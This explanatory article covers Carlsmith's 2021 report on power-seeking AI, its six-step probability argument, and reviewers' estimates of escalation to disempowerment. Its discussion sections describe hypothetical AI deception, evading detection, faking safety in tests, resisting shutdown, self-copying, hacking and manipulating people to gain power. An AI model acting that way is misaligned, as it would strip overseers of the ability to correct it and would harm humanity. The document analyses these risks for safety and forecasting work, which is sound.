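# Published estimates of the chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI would go on to disempower humanity

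## What the estimates measure

Since 2021, some researchers and forecasters have estimated how likely humanity would be to permanently lose control of its future if AI systems with the wrong goals were already in use and seeking power. People who had read the same argument and answered the same question gave probabilities from under 1 percent to 95 percent. The question in its usual form comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a long report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The report breaks the case for an AI catastrophe into six steps and assigns a probability to each. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) treats Carlsmith's version as a leading formulation of the argument, though Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks the argument fails.

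Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals might all pursue them. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe several ways such systems could gain power. They might be far better than people at the tasks that bring power, or there might be very many of them, since software is easy to copy. People might also hand them power because they are useful, as an army might let AI fly its drones.

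Carlsmith calls an AI's behavior misaligned when its designers did not intend it and the system's objectives caused it. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a stock is incompetent but not misaligned. If a program running an electrical grid has a flawed objective and sends electricity to only one of two towns during storms, its behavior is misaligned and may do a lot of harm, but it is not seeking power in the relevant sense. If the program broke into other computers to plan its routing better, or resisted the engineers who came to take it off the grid, that would be misaligned power-seeking, the behavior at issue here.

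### The six steps

Carlsmith's argument runs as follows, with 2070 as the deadline for all of it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build "APS systems", meaning AI with advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Building APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways proves much harder than building ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
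4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in misaligned ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars). This is high-impact failure.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. This is escalation.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

An APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that is good enough to represent what it would gain from having more power. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, makes plans but doesn't meet this last condition, because its model covers only the board. An APS system doesn't have to be superintelligent. It may be mediocre at most things, and it may consist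 of many smaller programs working together. Carlsmith deliberately made the definition broad enough to include some systems too weak to threaten anybody, which matters when interpreting the probabilities for the later steps.

Step 2 concerns APS systems in general, whether or not they are safe. If people want tables and can only make flammable ones, they have an incentive to make flammable tables. Step 3 compares two kinds of engineering problem, and the phrase about looking attractive is important because nobody would knowingly release a system that was useless or openly hostile. In Carlsmith's analogy, some people would use genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and will design vaccines and win elections for anyone who keeps them in food and entertainment, even though the chimpanzees would also take power if that brought them more of both.

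Carlsmith equates the trillion dollars in step 4 to roughly six Hurricane Katrinas. It is somewhat more than the cost he cites for Chernobyl (about $770 billion) and a small fraction of what Covid-19 cost the United States (about $16 trillion). A world could therefore reach step 4 with nearly all of its people, governments and armies intact. Step 5 concerns whether that world recovers, which depends on what Carlsmith calls correction, meaning that people notice the misaligned power-seeking and stop or reverse it.

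### Probabilities that assume other things

The probability of each claim after the first is conditional, meaning it assumes that the earlier claims have come true. Conditional probabilities are usually written with a vertical bar, so P(5 | 1–4) is the chance of claim 5 given claims 1 to 4.

Conditional probabilities combine by multiplication. Suppose the chance of a storm tonight is one half, and the chance that the roof leaks if there is a storm is one fifth. Then the chance of a storm and a leak is one half times one fifth, or one tenth. The same rule, applied five times over, gives the chance that Carlsmith's whole chain comes true:

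P(1–6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

Carlsmith's own numbers came to about 5 percent in 2021. He thought that was slightly too low, because such a catastrophe could also happen without all six claims being true, for instance if a system escaped from a laboratory before anyone chose to deploy it.

A high figure for step 5 can therefore go with a low estimate of the overall risk. One of the reviewers whom Open Philanthropy asked to assess Carlsmith's report gave 30 percent to step 5 but only 0.4 percent to the whole chain, chiefly because the reviewer doubted step 3. The two figures are consistent because the 30 percent applies only if the earlier steps happen, which the reviewer did not expect.

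The opposite mistake is to forget the condition and let doubts about the early steps lower the estimates for later ones. Somebody who thinks APS systems are unlikely to arrive by 2070 should give step 1 a low probability, but should judge step 5 as if the systems had arrived, aligning them had proved hard, and the trillion dollars of damage had happened. Lowering step 5 as well would count the same doubt twice. Thorstad restates Carlsmith's premises as unconditional claims, which makes them easier to examine one at a time, but a probability for "humanity will be disempowered" in that form is not an estimate of step 5. It can be no lower than the product of the first five terms above, and it may be higher, because disempowerment could also happen without all the earlier claims being true. People disagree about whether anyone can really imagine a condition they find improbable, and about whether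 splitting a claim into many steps pushes the final estimate down.

The estimates are credences, meaning personal degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, since they can't be calculated from a record of past cases. Open Philanthropy's instructions to the reviewers, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, include a way to pin down a credence by choosing between lotteries. Suppose one ticket pays $10,000 if Kanye West is the next president, and another pays $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1. A person who prefers the die ticket thinks West's chance is below 10 percent. If the number of winning faces is then changed until the person has no preference between the tickets, the die's chance of winning equals their credence.

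A bet that measures a conditional credence has to be cancelled if the condition fails. A credence of 40 percent in step 5 therefore means being indifferent between two tickets, both void unless steps 1 to 4 happen: one pays if disempowerment follows, and the other pays if a ten-sided die shows 1, 2, 3 or 4. The comparison has to stay a thought experiment, because the prize would be worth little after disempowerment. Open Philanthropy told reviewers that it wanted only a loose sense of where they stood, and that it preferred even rough numbers to words such as "plausible" or "significant risk". Carlsmith reported that his central estimate for the whole chain moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind at the time. Small differences between people's figures therefore carry very little information.

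Carlsmith explains in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, his post collecting the responses, that the superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) filled in a survey very similar to the one the other reviewers had completed. Both groups therefore answered nearly the same question at step 5.

### Disempowerment, extinction and existential catastrophe

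Step 5 ends in disempowerment, meaning that humans permanently lose collective control over their future, whether or not they die. This can happen without a single AI ruling the world. In reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner's answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Carlsmith imagined a world full of powerful AI systems, each trying to maximize the clicks on a different website. The systems compete and hold one another in check, but people and their institutions can no longer compete with any of them. Humans may survive for a long time in such a world, but their position resembles that of chimpanzees today, whose fate depends on humans even though no one person rules the world.

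Extinction is the death of every human being. If AI systems released a pathogen that killed everyone, that would be both extinction and disempowerment. Carlsmith's argument does not cover extinction that involves no AI, such as from an asteroid impact.

Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. This category is broader than extinction or disempowerment by AI. A nuclear war that left scattered survivors who could never rebuild would be an existential catastrophe, even though people were still alive and no AI was in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as outcomes that can overlap but are not equivalent.

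Carlsmith needs step 6 because disempowerment could conceivably turn out well, if the systems that took over built a future worth having. He thought this unlikely, but the reviewer whose total estimate was 0.4 percent gave step 6 only 75 percent. That reviewer suggested the example of an AI like a benign dictator, good in most respects by our lights but determined not to give up power. Carlsmith answered that if people in that world could still direct large resources as they wished, he would be inclined not to call it disempowerment.

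That exchange exposes a weakness in the question, which is that people can understand "disempowerment" differently. The same reviewer found it hard to picture accidental disempowerment outside dramatic cases such as everyone being killed. Carlsmith required only that humans lose the resources and opportunities to pursue their ends, and he conceded that a takeover through voluntary trade that most people would not have wanted on reflection was an edge case. A respondent who pictures mass death at step 5 will probably give a lower number than one who pictures a loss of economic influence, though both think they are answering the same question. Nobody knows how much of the spread in the published figures comes from this. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) includes in its research agenda the question of how to quantify the risk of disempowerment that does not imply extinction.

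### Two starting points

None of Carlsmith's six steps gives the probability that humanity loses control if somebody deploys a misaligned AI system, which is perhaps the most natural thing to ask. Carlsmith defines deployment as the point where a system leaves development and testing for a position of real influence in the world, and that point falls between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 is only about which systems are easy to build, and it could be true before anyone had deployed one. By the end of step 4, misaligned systems have been deployed and have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

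The chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI would go on to disempower humanity lies between two published quantities. One is the figure for step 5, which starts after step 4. The other is the combined step, which starts after step 3 and is the product of the figures for steps 4 and 5. With Carlsmith's figures of 65 percent for step 4 and 40 percent for step 5, the combined step is 26 percent.

A little algebra shows that the answer to the natural question should lie between the two. Take steps 1 to 3 as given throughout, and let D stand for the deployment of a misaligned system. Then

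combined step = P(D) × P(4 | D) × P(5 | 4)

chance of disempowerment given deployment = P(4 | D) × P(5 | 4)

Because no probability is greater than 1, dropping a factor never lowers the result. The chance given deployment is therefore at least the combined step and at most P(5 | 4), the figure for step 5. For Carlsmith, that range is 26 to 40 percent. The calculation leaves out a possibility he raised with a reviewer, that AI systems might run an economy of their own and outgrow human institutions without causing any "damage". Including it would raise the answer a little, but the answer would exceed the step 5 figure only if disempowerment were more likely without the trillion-dollar disaster than after it.

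The answer's position in the range depends on how misaligned a system must be to count. Thorstad points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned to some degree. If faults that small count, somebody is almost certain to deploy a misaligned system once step 3 holds, so P(D) is close to 1 and the answer is close to the figure for the combined step. If only drastic misalignment counts, the kind that would nearly always lead to high-impact failure, the answer is close to the figure for step 5.

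The combined step may also be better for comparing people's estimates. The reviewer mentioned above had trouble judging steps 4 and 5 separately, because a trillion dollars of damage might mean a financial crash, a pandemic, a bad economic policy or a war, which are not equally alarming. This reviewer would rather have skipped step 4 and estimated disempowerment directly. Someone who imagines step 4 as a terrifying near-takeover might put step 4 at 20 percent and step 5 at 75 percent, while someone who imagines a costly but ordinary mess might put them at 50 and 30 percent. Their step 5 estimates differ widely, but both give 15 percent for the combined step.

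Risk analysts have a practical reason to estimate separately what happens after a misaligned system is deployed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats the risk from loss of control as depending on the probability that someone deploys a misaligned system and the harm to expect if they do. Wars among lesser powers could raise both, by hurrying systems into use with fewer safeguards and by weakening the institutions that would have to notice a problem and respond. Better testing before release addresses the probability of deployment, while monitoring and the means to shut systems down address the harm that follows. A government cannot tell from a single overall probability which of these measures it needs more of.

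Nuclear engineers split the risk from a reactor at a similar point. They estimate how often the core is likely to be damaged and, separately, how likely a damaged core is to release a large amount of radioactive material, which the containment building is there to prevent. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the core melted, but the containment held most of the radioactive material in. Escalation corresponds to the large release, but the comparison is limited. Engineers can test a containment building, and, as Carlsmith observes, nuclear contamination is not trying to spread. A power-seeking AI system would look for a weak point in the safeguards around it, and might well behave as intended until it found one.

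## Carlsmith's 40 percent and the reasoning behind it

Carlsmith gave his probabilities in April 2021, at the end of the report. He called them unstable and offered them mainly so that readers could see where they disagreed with him. In the table, the second column gives the probability he assigned to each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The other two columns are calculated from those probabilities.

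| Step | Credence, given the earlier steps | Chance that events get through this step | Chance that they stop at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| 4. High-impact failure | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
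| 5. Escalation | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith's estimates imply a nearly 80 percent chance that at least one of the first three steps does not hold. The 40 percent applies only if there is a trillion-dollar failure, which has a 13.5 percent chance. Overall, there is an 8.1 percent chance that such a failure happens and people recover, and a 5.4 percent chance that it happens and they don't.

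Step 5 assumes the earlier steps, so the reasons for those steps describe the world in which escalation would happen. Carlsmith based step 1 on his own sense of how fast AI was progressing, informed by Open Philanthropy's studies and expert opinion, and he invited readers to substitute their own number. He put step 2 at 80 percent because planning and an understanding of the world would help with much of the work people want AI to do. The remaining 20 percent covers the chance that collections of narrow programs could do that work without adding up to an APS system.

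He found step 3 harder to judge. He thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever the situation. But developers might not need one, because a system is safe in practice if it behaves well in the situations it actually meets. Developers can influence those situations, for instance by limiting what the system can do or by monitoring it. A system might pretend to be safer than it is, but only if it cared enough about the future to want to be deployed and nobody caught it. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many of the other problems. He therefore put step 3 at 40 percent. Step 5 begins in a grim situation because these easier ways of avoiding the problem have already failed.

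### Why he does not assume a rapid take-off

Carlsmith wrote that correcting a power-seeking system could be anything from trivial to nearly impossible. A laboratory might shut down a system after noticing that it had tried to open a Bitcoin wallet. But if the system had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, nobody could be sure it was gone. He thought humanity's efforts might well avert catastrophe, but saw no guarantee.

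Much of the earlier writing on AI risk concentrated on a sudden jump in ability, known as take-off. Carlsmith separates five ideas that people often run together under that name:

- Progress is fast in calendar time.
- Progress is discontinuous, meaning much faster than past trends predicted.
- One company or one AI system ends up far ahead of everybody else.
- AI speeds up AI research in a feedback loop, which produces an "intelligence explosion".
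- A single system improves itself over and over.

These can occur separately. Progress could be very fast and still follow the earlier trend, with several companies at about the same level. It could also be fast without a feedback loop, if a large stock of computing power already existed when the right software was developed.

He assumes none of the five in estimating step 5. Carlsmith (2022), in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, told an audience at Harvard that a slow catastrophe would still be a catastrophe. He does think speed makes matters worse, because faster progress leaves less time to learn from failures and causes more general upheaval. It also turns a lead of a few months into a larger gap in ability, which could benefit a misaligned system as easily as a company.

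### Warning shots

If progress is gradual, people should get some warning. Weaker systems are easier to stop and worse at judging when somebody will stop them, so misaligned power-seeking would probably show up first in systems that people can still control. Carlsmith expected developers to try to provoke it in contained tests. An AI agent that lied to its operators, broke out of its test environment or took resources without permission would be a warning shot, and he thought it should worry people a great deal. Only a system sophisticated enough to tell a test from real use could show the most alarming kind, behaving well during tests while planning to seek power afterwards.

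Ben Garfinkel, who has critically examined the classic arguments for AI risk, drew an optimistic conclusion from this. He said that if the problem is real and progress is gradual, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably would not continue with systems that kept failing that way. Carlsmith quotes him and then gives three reasons for doubt.

Recognizing a problem does not solve it, and worse, people may mistake a patch for a solution. Developers who penalize a system for lying may improve its behavior without changing its objectives, by teaching it to avoid only the lies they can detect. The training may even show it which lies those are.

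Another is that warnings may become rarer as systems improve, whether or not the systems are any safer. More capable systems are better at working out what people want to see and which attempts to gain power people would catch. Developers could then conclude that they had fixed the earlier problems, or that those problems had come from the systems' lack of ability. Carlsmith adds that the period of clumsy, visible power-seeking might be very short or not happen at all. Understanding why power is useful and how to avoid getting caught may be much the same skill, so a system that learns one may soon learn the other.

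His third reason is that some people would carry on even if everybody knew about the danger. They might think the risk is lower than others do, or accept it for the sake of profit, power or some urgent social benefit. Their competitors would feel pressure to follow. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at high levels by the late 1960s, a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, and emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote. He concedes that the comparison is loose, since harm from AI could be quicker, more direct and easier to trace to whoever caused it.

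Asked at the Harvard talk whether Covid-19 showed that warnings work, Carlsmith was fairly pessimistic. People he knew who worked on preventing pandemics had found governments' response disappointing. He thought an incident in which an AI system stole cryptocurrency or killed someone, for example, would easily get people's attention. He was less sure that this attention would lead to measures strong enough to prevent a larger repeat. His best guess was that people would know about the problem and go ahead anyway.

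Most warning shots would come before step 4, so these doubts apply mainly to the 65 percent estimate. Step 5 begins after people have had those warnings and suffered a trillion dollars of damage anyway. That would be evidence that people respond badly to small incidents, but the damage would also be a much bigger warning than any before it, and could prompt the response that the smaller ones did not.

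### Competition for power

Deployed systems that sought power in misaligned ways would compete with humans and with each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "unipolar scenario" for an outcome in which a single agent comes to dominate. Carlsmith's argument does not require one, as his comparison with chimpanzees shows. He thinks the human position would be tenuous if nearly all of the most capable APS systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and those systems were producing most of the world's scientific and economic growth.

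Carlsmith also points out limits to the chimpanzee comparison. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice, so greater intelligence does not always bring control. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people will have a lot of influence over how they build AI.

Two further points make the outcome of such a competition harder to predict. First, a system's success depends on its opponents as well as on its own ability, and those opponents would have better ways to detect and contain bad behavior than institutions had in 2021, some of them run by AI systems that people had managed to align. Second, an APS system's abilities might fall anywhere between being better than humans at something and being able to do anything.

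Carlsmith then lists eleven factors that would affect how much power a misaligned system could gain. Several concern how it could make itself stronger. It could improve its own abilities, but this might take computing power, data and trial and error in the physical world, and its original training may already have been extremely expensive. A system that outperformed the best individual people would not necessarily outperform the best organizations with the best tools. With more computing power it could run faster or run many copies of itself, but everybody else would want the same chips, and a factory to make them costs billions of dollars. It could get money by stealing, investing or trading, but how much would depend on where it started and whom it was up against. Developing new technology might require laboratories, workers and physical experiments.

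It would also have to avoid getting caught. Governments, companies and data center owners would be watching for trouble, and large-scale research or manufacturing is hard to hide. Skill at hacking would help with almost everything else on the list, but only to the extent that it beat the computer defenses of the time.

Some of the ways a system could gain power involve people. It could pay them, make them promises, persuade them or threaten them. It could influence politics and public argument, and Carlsmith gives Russia's interference in the 2016 American election as a rough model of this. It could also spread enough mistrust to weaken the institutions that might stop it. The more factories, vehicles and weapons ran without people, the less the system would need them, since it could take over an automated factory more easily than one that needed a willing workforce.

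Copies of one system might also coordinate far better than human groups do, and systems with quite different goals might cooperate against humans. He gives no particular limit on this advantage. The last item on the list is destruction, or the threat of it, for instance with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or attacks on food and water supplies. A pathogen would not harm an AI system, and threats of retaliation might not deter one that had no known location. But people would also have an advantage, because they built the world's infrastructure to suit themselves. A system might also gain most of its power peacefully, by selling things people wanted, and developers might have removed any willingness to hurt people while leaving it misaligned in other ways.

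The list shows that there are many ways to gain power and that nearly all of them have obstacles, but not how a system would get from some power to permanent control over everyone. Haydn Belfield raised this problem in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* (2021), the forum post in which Carlsmith announced the report. Belfield called step 5 a key premise and the one he had most questions about, and said the discussion of competition had not given him a sense of how the power-seeking would scale up, disempower everyone and be permanent. Carlsmith agreed that the report could say more about this. Belfield also noted that ten of the eleven factors would equally help a small group of power-hungry humans who controlled advanced AI. Carlsmith said that this worried him too, but that he had limited the report to misalignment.

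The 40 percent is Carlsmith's judgment about the whole situation. He made it with these mechanisms in mind but did not calculate it from them.

### Recalls, laws and treaties

The main reason for optimism at step 5 is that people react to failures. Carlsmith thought it plausible that AI systems would steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and that people would contain each incident, even if some did a lot of harm first. After a serious one, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or sign treaties. A frightening enough failure might lead to a worldwide ban on certain automated systems, which would otherwise be out of the question.

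He offers some precedents, which he says reflect his impression of the history. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, perhaps to the world's overall loss. Someone forecasting in 1950 would probably have expected more countries to have nuclear weapons by 2021, and more use of them. Scientists have held back from cloning humans and from some kinds of human genetic engineering, mostly for ethical reasons.

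The precedents fit step 5 imperfectly. Countries that turned away from nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, and few people stood to gain much from cloning humans, whereas under step 2 there are strong incentives to build APS systems. Nuclear weapons are a closer match, since many governments wanted them. But bombs require enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track, and software is much easier to copy and hide.

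Carlsmith describes several ways in which the reactions could fail. Capabilities might grow faster than people could respond, especially if AI was doing more and more of the work of developing AI. Failures might also continue while everybody watched them get worse, if safety methods stopped working on more capable systems or made systems too expensive or too limited. Researchers sometimes call this penalty an alignment tax. If safe systems are more expensive or less capable than risky ones, careful companies fall behind careless ones, and people who use safe AI to defend against misaligned AI have weaker tools.

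A misaligned system with long-term goals might also behave well for years after deployment because the risk of getting caught outweighed the gain. That might change if other misaligned systems caused enough disorder. The trillion-dollar disaster of step 4 would then make further power-seeking more attractive, just when institutions were least able to deal with it.

Carlsmith thought a lasting correction would have to change at least one of the conditions that caused the trouble: the difficulty of making APS systems safe, the strong incentives to use them anyway, or the number of people in a position to take the risk. He thought this might well prove difficult.

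People might also accept a partial loss if a system had made so many copies of itself that removing them meant shutting down the internet, or if it controlled dangerous enough weapons. They might then confine it to a limited domain or share power with it. Carlsmith did not analyze such compromises in depth, but he doubted that they would last, since a system with long-term goals that had already taken power against people's wishes would have strong reason to take more. Shared power is not disempowerment, so a stable compromise counts toward the 60 percent of cases in which escalation does not happen. If the compromise breaks down in the system's favor, the case counts toward the 40 percent.

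### From a trillion dollars to everything

Carlsmith gave step 4 a credence of 65 percent because steps 2 and 3 already describe a world in which people are probably building systems that would seek power if deployed and that are tempting to deploy. He gave three considerations for the other 35 percent:

- He expected a good number of warning shots first, so a disaster on this scale would mean that people had not responded to them adequately.
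- The systems might have short time horizons or limited abilities, which would limit the damage.
- A trillion dollars is a very large mistake, and customers, regulators and the companies themselves would have strong reasons to prevent it. He mentions elsewhere that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

He weighed these against the large number of people and organizations that could deploy APS systems, and the wide differences in how careful they would be. He was pessimistic about international coordination. He also thought market incentives would not reflect the full harm of a disaster, since most of it would fall on the long-term future. Step 4 can happen without any single reckless deployment, because the trillion dollars in damage is a total across all the systems involved, and many small risks add up.

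Carlsmith explained the 40 percent for step 5 in only a few sentences. A trillion dollars of damage falls short of nearly everyone on Earth losing control, and he did not think the first would inevitably grow into the second, especially if AI progressed slowly. But damage on that scale would mean that systems that are hard to make safe were already in use and that people had failed to prevent a very large disaster, and whatever made the disaster possible might still be there. "Things are looking dire," he wrote, and he thought it possible but far from certain that the world would respond adequately. In a later note on a shorter version of the report, he called it "plausible" that whatever people did to contain and correct the problem would fail.

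Carlsmith gives no separate figures for fast and slow take-off, although he plainly thinks the difference matters. An invented example shows how much it could matter. Suppose someone thinks that escalation is 70 percent likely if AI progress is fast and 30 percent likely if it is slow, and that, given steps 1 to 4, there is a 25 percent chance that it is fast. Their figure for step 5 is 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30 = 40 percent. Someone who agrees about both cases but puts the chance of fast progress at 75 percent gets 60 percent.

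### Why disempowerment would be a catastrophe

Carlsmith gave step 6 a credence of 95 percent and admitted that he had not thought about it very much. His doubt was about what the AI systems would do with the future once they controlled it.

Carlsmith rejects the hope that all sufficiently intelligent beings will come to want the same good things, perhaps because those things are objectively right. A program designed to lose at chess will get better at losing as it becomes more intelligent, and it won't come to see that it ought to win. Teaching it what people mean by "good" and "right" wouldn't change its goal either. He takes more seriously the idea that intelligent agents might learn to cooperate because cooperation benefits them, but he notes that strategic, intelligent humans have committed many atrocities. AI systems much more powerful than humans might have little to gain from being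 kind to them. Other grounds for hope are that the systems might be conscious and enjoy their existence, or might share some human values.

Carlsmith was concerned about disempowerment that nobody chose. He thought that sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, might be right, and that AI systems might even have a just claim to political rights. But he wanted people to make that decision deliberately and with an understanding of the stakes, and he feared that they would lose control before they could do so.

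Step 6 changes the result very little because its probability is 95 percent. It turns a 5.4 percent chance of disempowerment by 2070 into a 5.1 percent chance of existential catastrophe.

### What the figures imply together

Carlsmith rounded the 5.1 percent to 5 and said he would probably add a point or two for other routes to catastrophe, though he has since raised his total to more than 10 percent. Two general doubts also lowered his original estimate. The whole story seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody had discussed. He also knew that the people he talked to about AI risk, including his friends and colleagues, were mostly already worried about it. He said he had taken both doubts into account, but only hazily.

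Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply a chance of between 26 percent (the combined step) and 40 percent (step 5) that humanity loses control if somebody deploys a misaligned system. He gave no separate figure for the chance that somebody deploys such a system, and the estimate depends on it. If that chance were 80 percent given steps 1 to 3, the chance of disempowerment given deployment would be 26 percent divided by 0.8, or 32.5 percent.

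The appendix to the report contains a shorter version of the argument. Carlsmith wrote it partly because he worried that a long chain of steps might distort the result. It has three steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070: 65 percent.
2. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are attractive to deploy: 35 percent.
3. Deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe: 20 percent.

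These multiply to about 4.6 percent, which he again rounded to 5. The 20 percent is the closest he comes to directly estimating the chance of catastrophe once misaligned systems are tempting to deploy, because it skips the trillion-dollar stage. The matching figure from the longer version is 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 24.7 percent.

The two figures differ partly because the six-step figure, 24.7 percent, assumes strong incentives to build APS systems, and the 20 percent does not. Carlsmith put the second step of the short version at 35 percent instead of 40 for the same reason, since he thought an unsafe system was less likely to be attractive enough to deploy without strong incentives. By his numbers, strong incentives and hard alignment occur together in 0.80 × 0.40, or 32 percent, of the futures in which APS systems are possible, which is about nine-tenths of the 35 percent. If catastrophe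 happened only in those futures, the 24.7 percent would shrink to about 22.6. The remaining difference from 20 percent is small enough to be rounding.

He also reversed both versions to check whether it mattered that every step led toward disaster. He estimated the chance that things would go well at each step, such as 60 percent that power-seeking does not escalate. Both reversed versions gave about a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had tried to make his numbers consistent across all the versions and, as he said, had become used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

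When Carlsmith used low-end estimates for every step, the total was about 0.1 percent, and with high-end estimates it was about 40 percent. Over six steps, those totals require average probabilities of about 32 percent and 86 percent per step (using the geometric mean, because the probabilities are multiplied). Moderate shifts of opinion at each step, all in the same direction, therefore change the total by a factor of 400. He found that the range narrowed somewhat when he sampled at random from a distribution for each step, but this method missed some of the ways the steps might be correlated.

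In the discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger objected that 5 percent meant 95 percent confidence that no such catastrophe would happen by 2070, which he thought was far too sure. Carlsmith replied that he was open to the figure being too low or too high. He said he would have raised it if a field of experts as large and established as climate science, with comparably good models, had agreed on a higher number. He also would have raised it if forecasters with a record of predicting catastrophes of this sort decades ahead had put the chance above 5 percent.

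The range from 0.1 to 40 percent applies to the whole chain, and Carlsmith published no range for step 5 alone. With the other five figures fixed, the total is about 12.8 percent multiplied by the probability of escalation in step 5. If a trillion-dollar failure were certain to end in disempowerment, his total would rise from 5 percent to just under 13 percent, and if the chance of escalation were only 5 percent, the total would fall to 0.6 percent.

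## Reviewers who put the chance at half or less

In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked a number of people to read a draft of Carlsmith's report, answer twenty questions about it and give their own probability for each step. Carlsmith collected the answers that December in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, with his replies to some of them. Twelve reviews are public, including one by the forecaster Eli Lifland added in October 2022 and one by the philosopher Ben Levinstein added in July 2023. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format.

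The reviewers are not a representative sample of any profession. When a reader of the *Reviews* post remarked on the lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers, Carlsmith replied that learning how that field would react had not been the priority. Open Philanthropy invited some people because it expected them to disagree with the report, in one direction or the other, and wanted to hear the best objections. It invited others to see how thoughtful people with different backgrounds would respond. A few came through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, then a research center at Oxford. The group's median estimate depends a good deal on how many people Open Philanthropy invited from each side.

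The reviewers had also read Carlsmith's figures in the draft before giving their own, and Open Philanthropy listed all six again before asking for an overall estimate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the reviewers, adopted three of them. A commenter on the post, who estimated about 50 percent for the whole chain, admitted to having "hopelessly anchored on almost everything in the report". People who had seen no numbers might have disagreed even more.

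In Open Philanthropy's question about step 5, "in aggregate" means that many systems could bring about the outcome together, and "permanently" rules out a loss of control that people later reverse.

The table lists the reviewers in order of their answers to step 5. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Reviewer | Step 4: high-impact failure | Step 5: escalation | Combined step |
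|---|---|---|---|
| Second anonymous reviewer, academic computer scientist | over 80% | far below 1% | below 1% |
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, researcher on economic growth | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| Ben Garfinkel, AI governance researcher | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Christian Tarsney, philosopher | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Ben Levinstein, philosopher | 80% | 50% | 40% |
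| Neel Nanda, AI safety researcher | 63% | 64% | 40% |
| David Wallace, philosopher of physics | 95% | 75% | 71% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| First anonymous reviewer, software engineer on an AI research team | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecasting researcher | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Nate Soares, AI alignment researcher | not given | not given | 95% for steps 4 to 6 together |
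| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65% | 40% | 26% |

The eleven reviewers who gave a figure for step 5 had a median of 50 percent, and only four were below Carlsmith's 40. On steps 4 and 5 combined, the reviewers look more optimistic than he does, with a median of 20 percent against his 26. That is also lower than the 33 percent or so that comes from multiplying their median on step 5 by their median on step 4, which was 65 percent, the same as his. The combined median is lower because the reviewers who thought escalation likely did not always expect a trillion-dollar failure. The software engineer is the clearest case, with 90 percent on step 5 but only 10 percent on step 4.

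Soares merged the last three steps and put 95 percent on them together, given that APS systems are possible and hard to align, so his figure for step 5 alone must be at least 95 percent. Including him would move the median on step 5 to 57 percent and the combined median to 30 percent. With so few respondents, adding one can shift the result by ten points.

### Aschenbrenner's case for correction

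Aschenbrenner, who described himself as "less steeped in the AI debate", accepted Carlsmith's figures for steps 2, 3 and 4 and halved the one for step 5. He thought damage on the scale of climate change was quite plausible, since a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of harm without powerful AI. But he thought people could very likely stop an AI that had done that much damage from then taking over the world.

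His main reason was that any misaligned system would have rivals. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he called human society a collection of "depraved agents" who keep one another in check. His example was China, which many people consider badly misaligned. It has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the second-largest military, and it probably seeks power. China worried him, but he thought competition was generally very good at containing such agents. Society had also kept Amazon more or less useful, although the company's aims are not humanity's. He suspected that people who fear a much cleverer AI tacitly assume that it would have no equals. He agreed that "we are doomed" if somebody in a garage could suddenly build an advanced APS system in a world like today's, but he expected such systems to arrive in a world already full of other capable AI.

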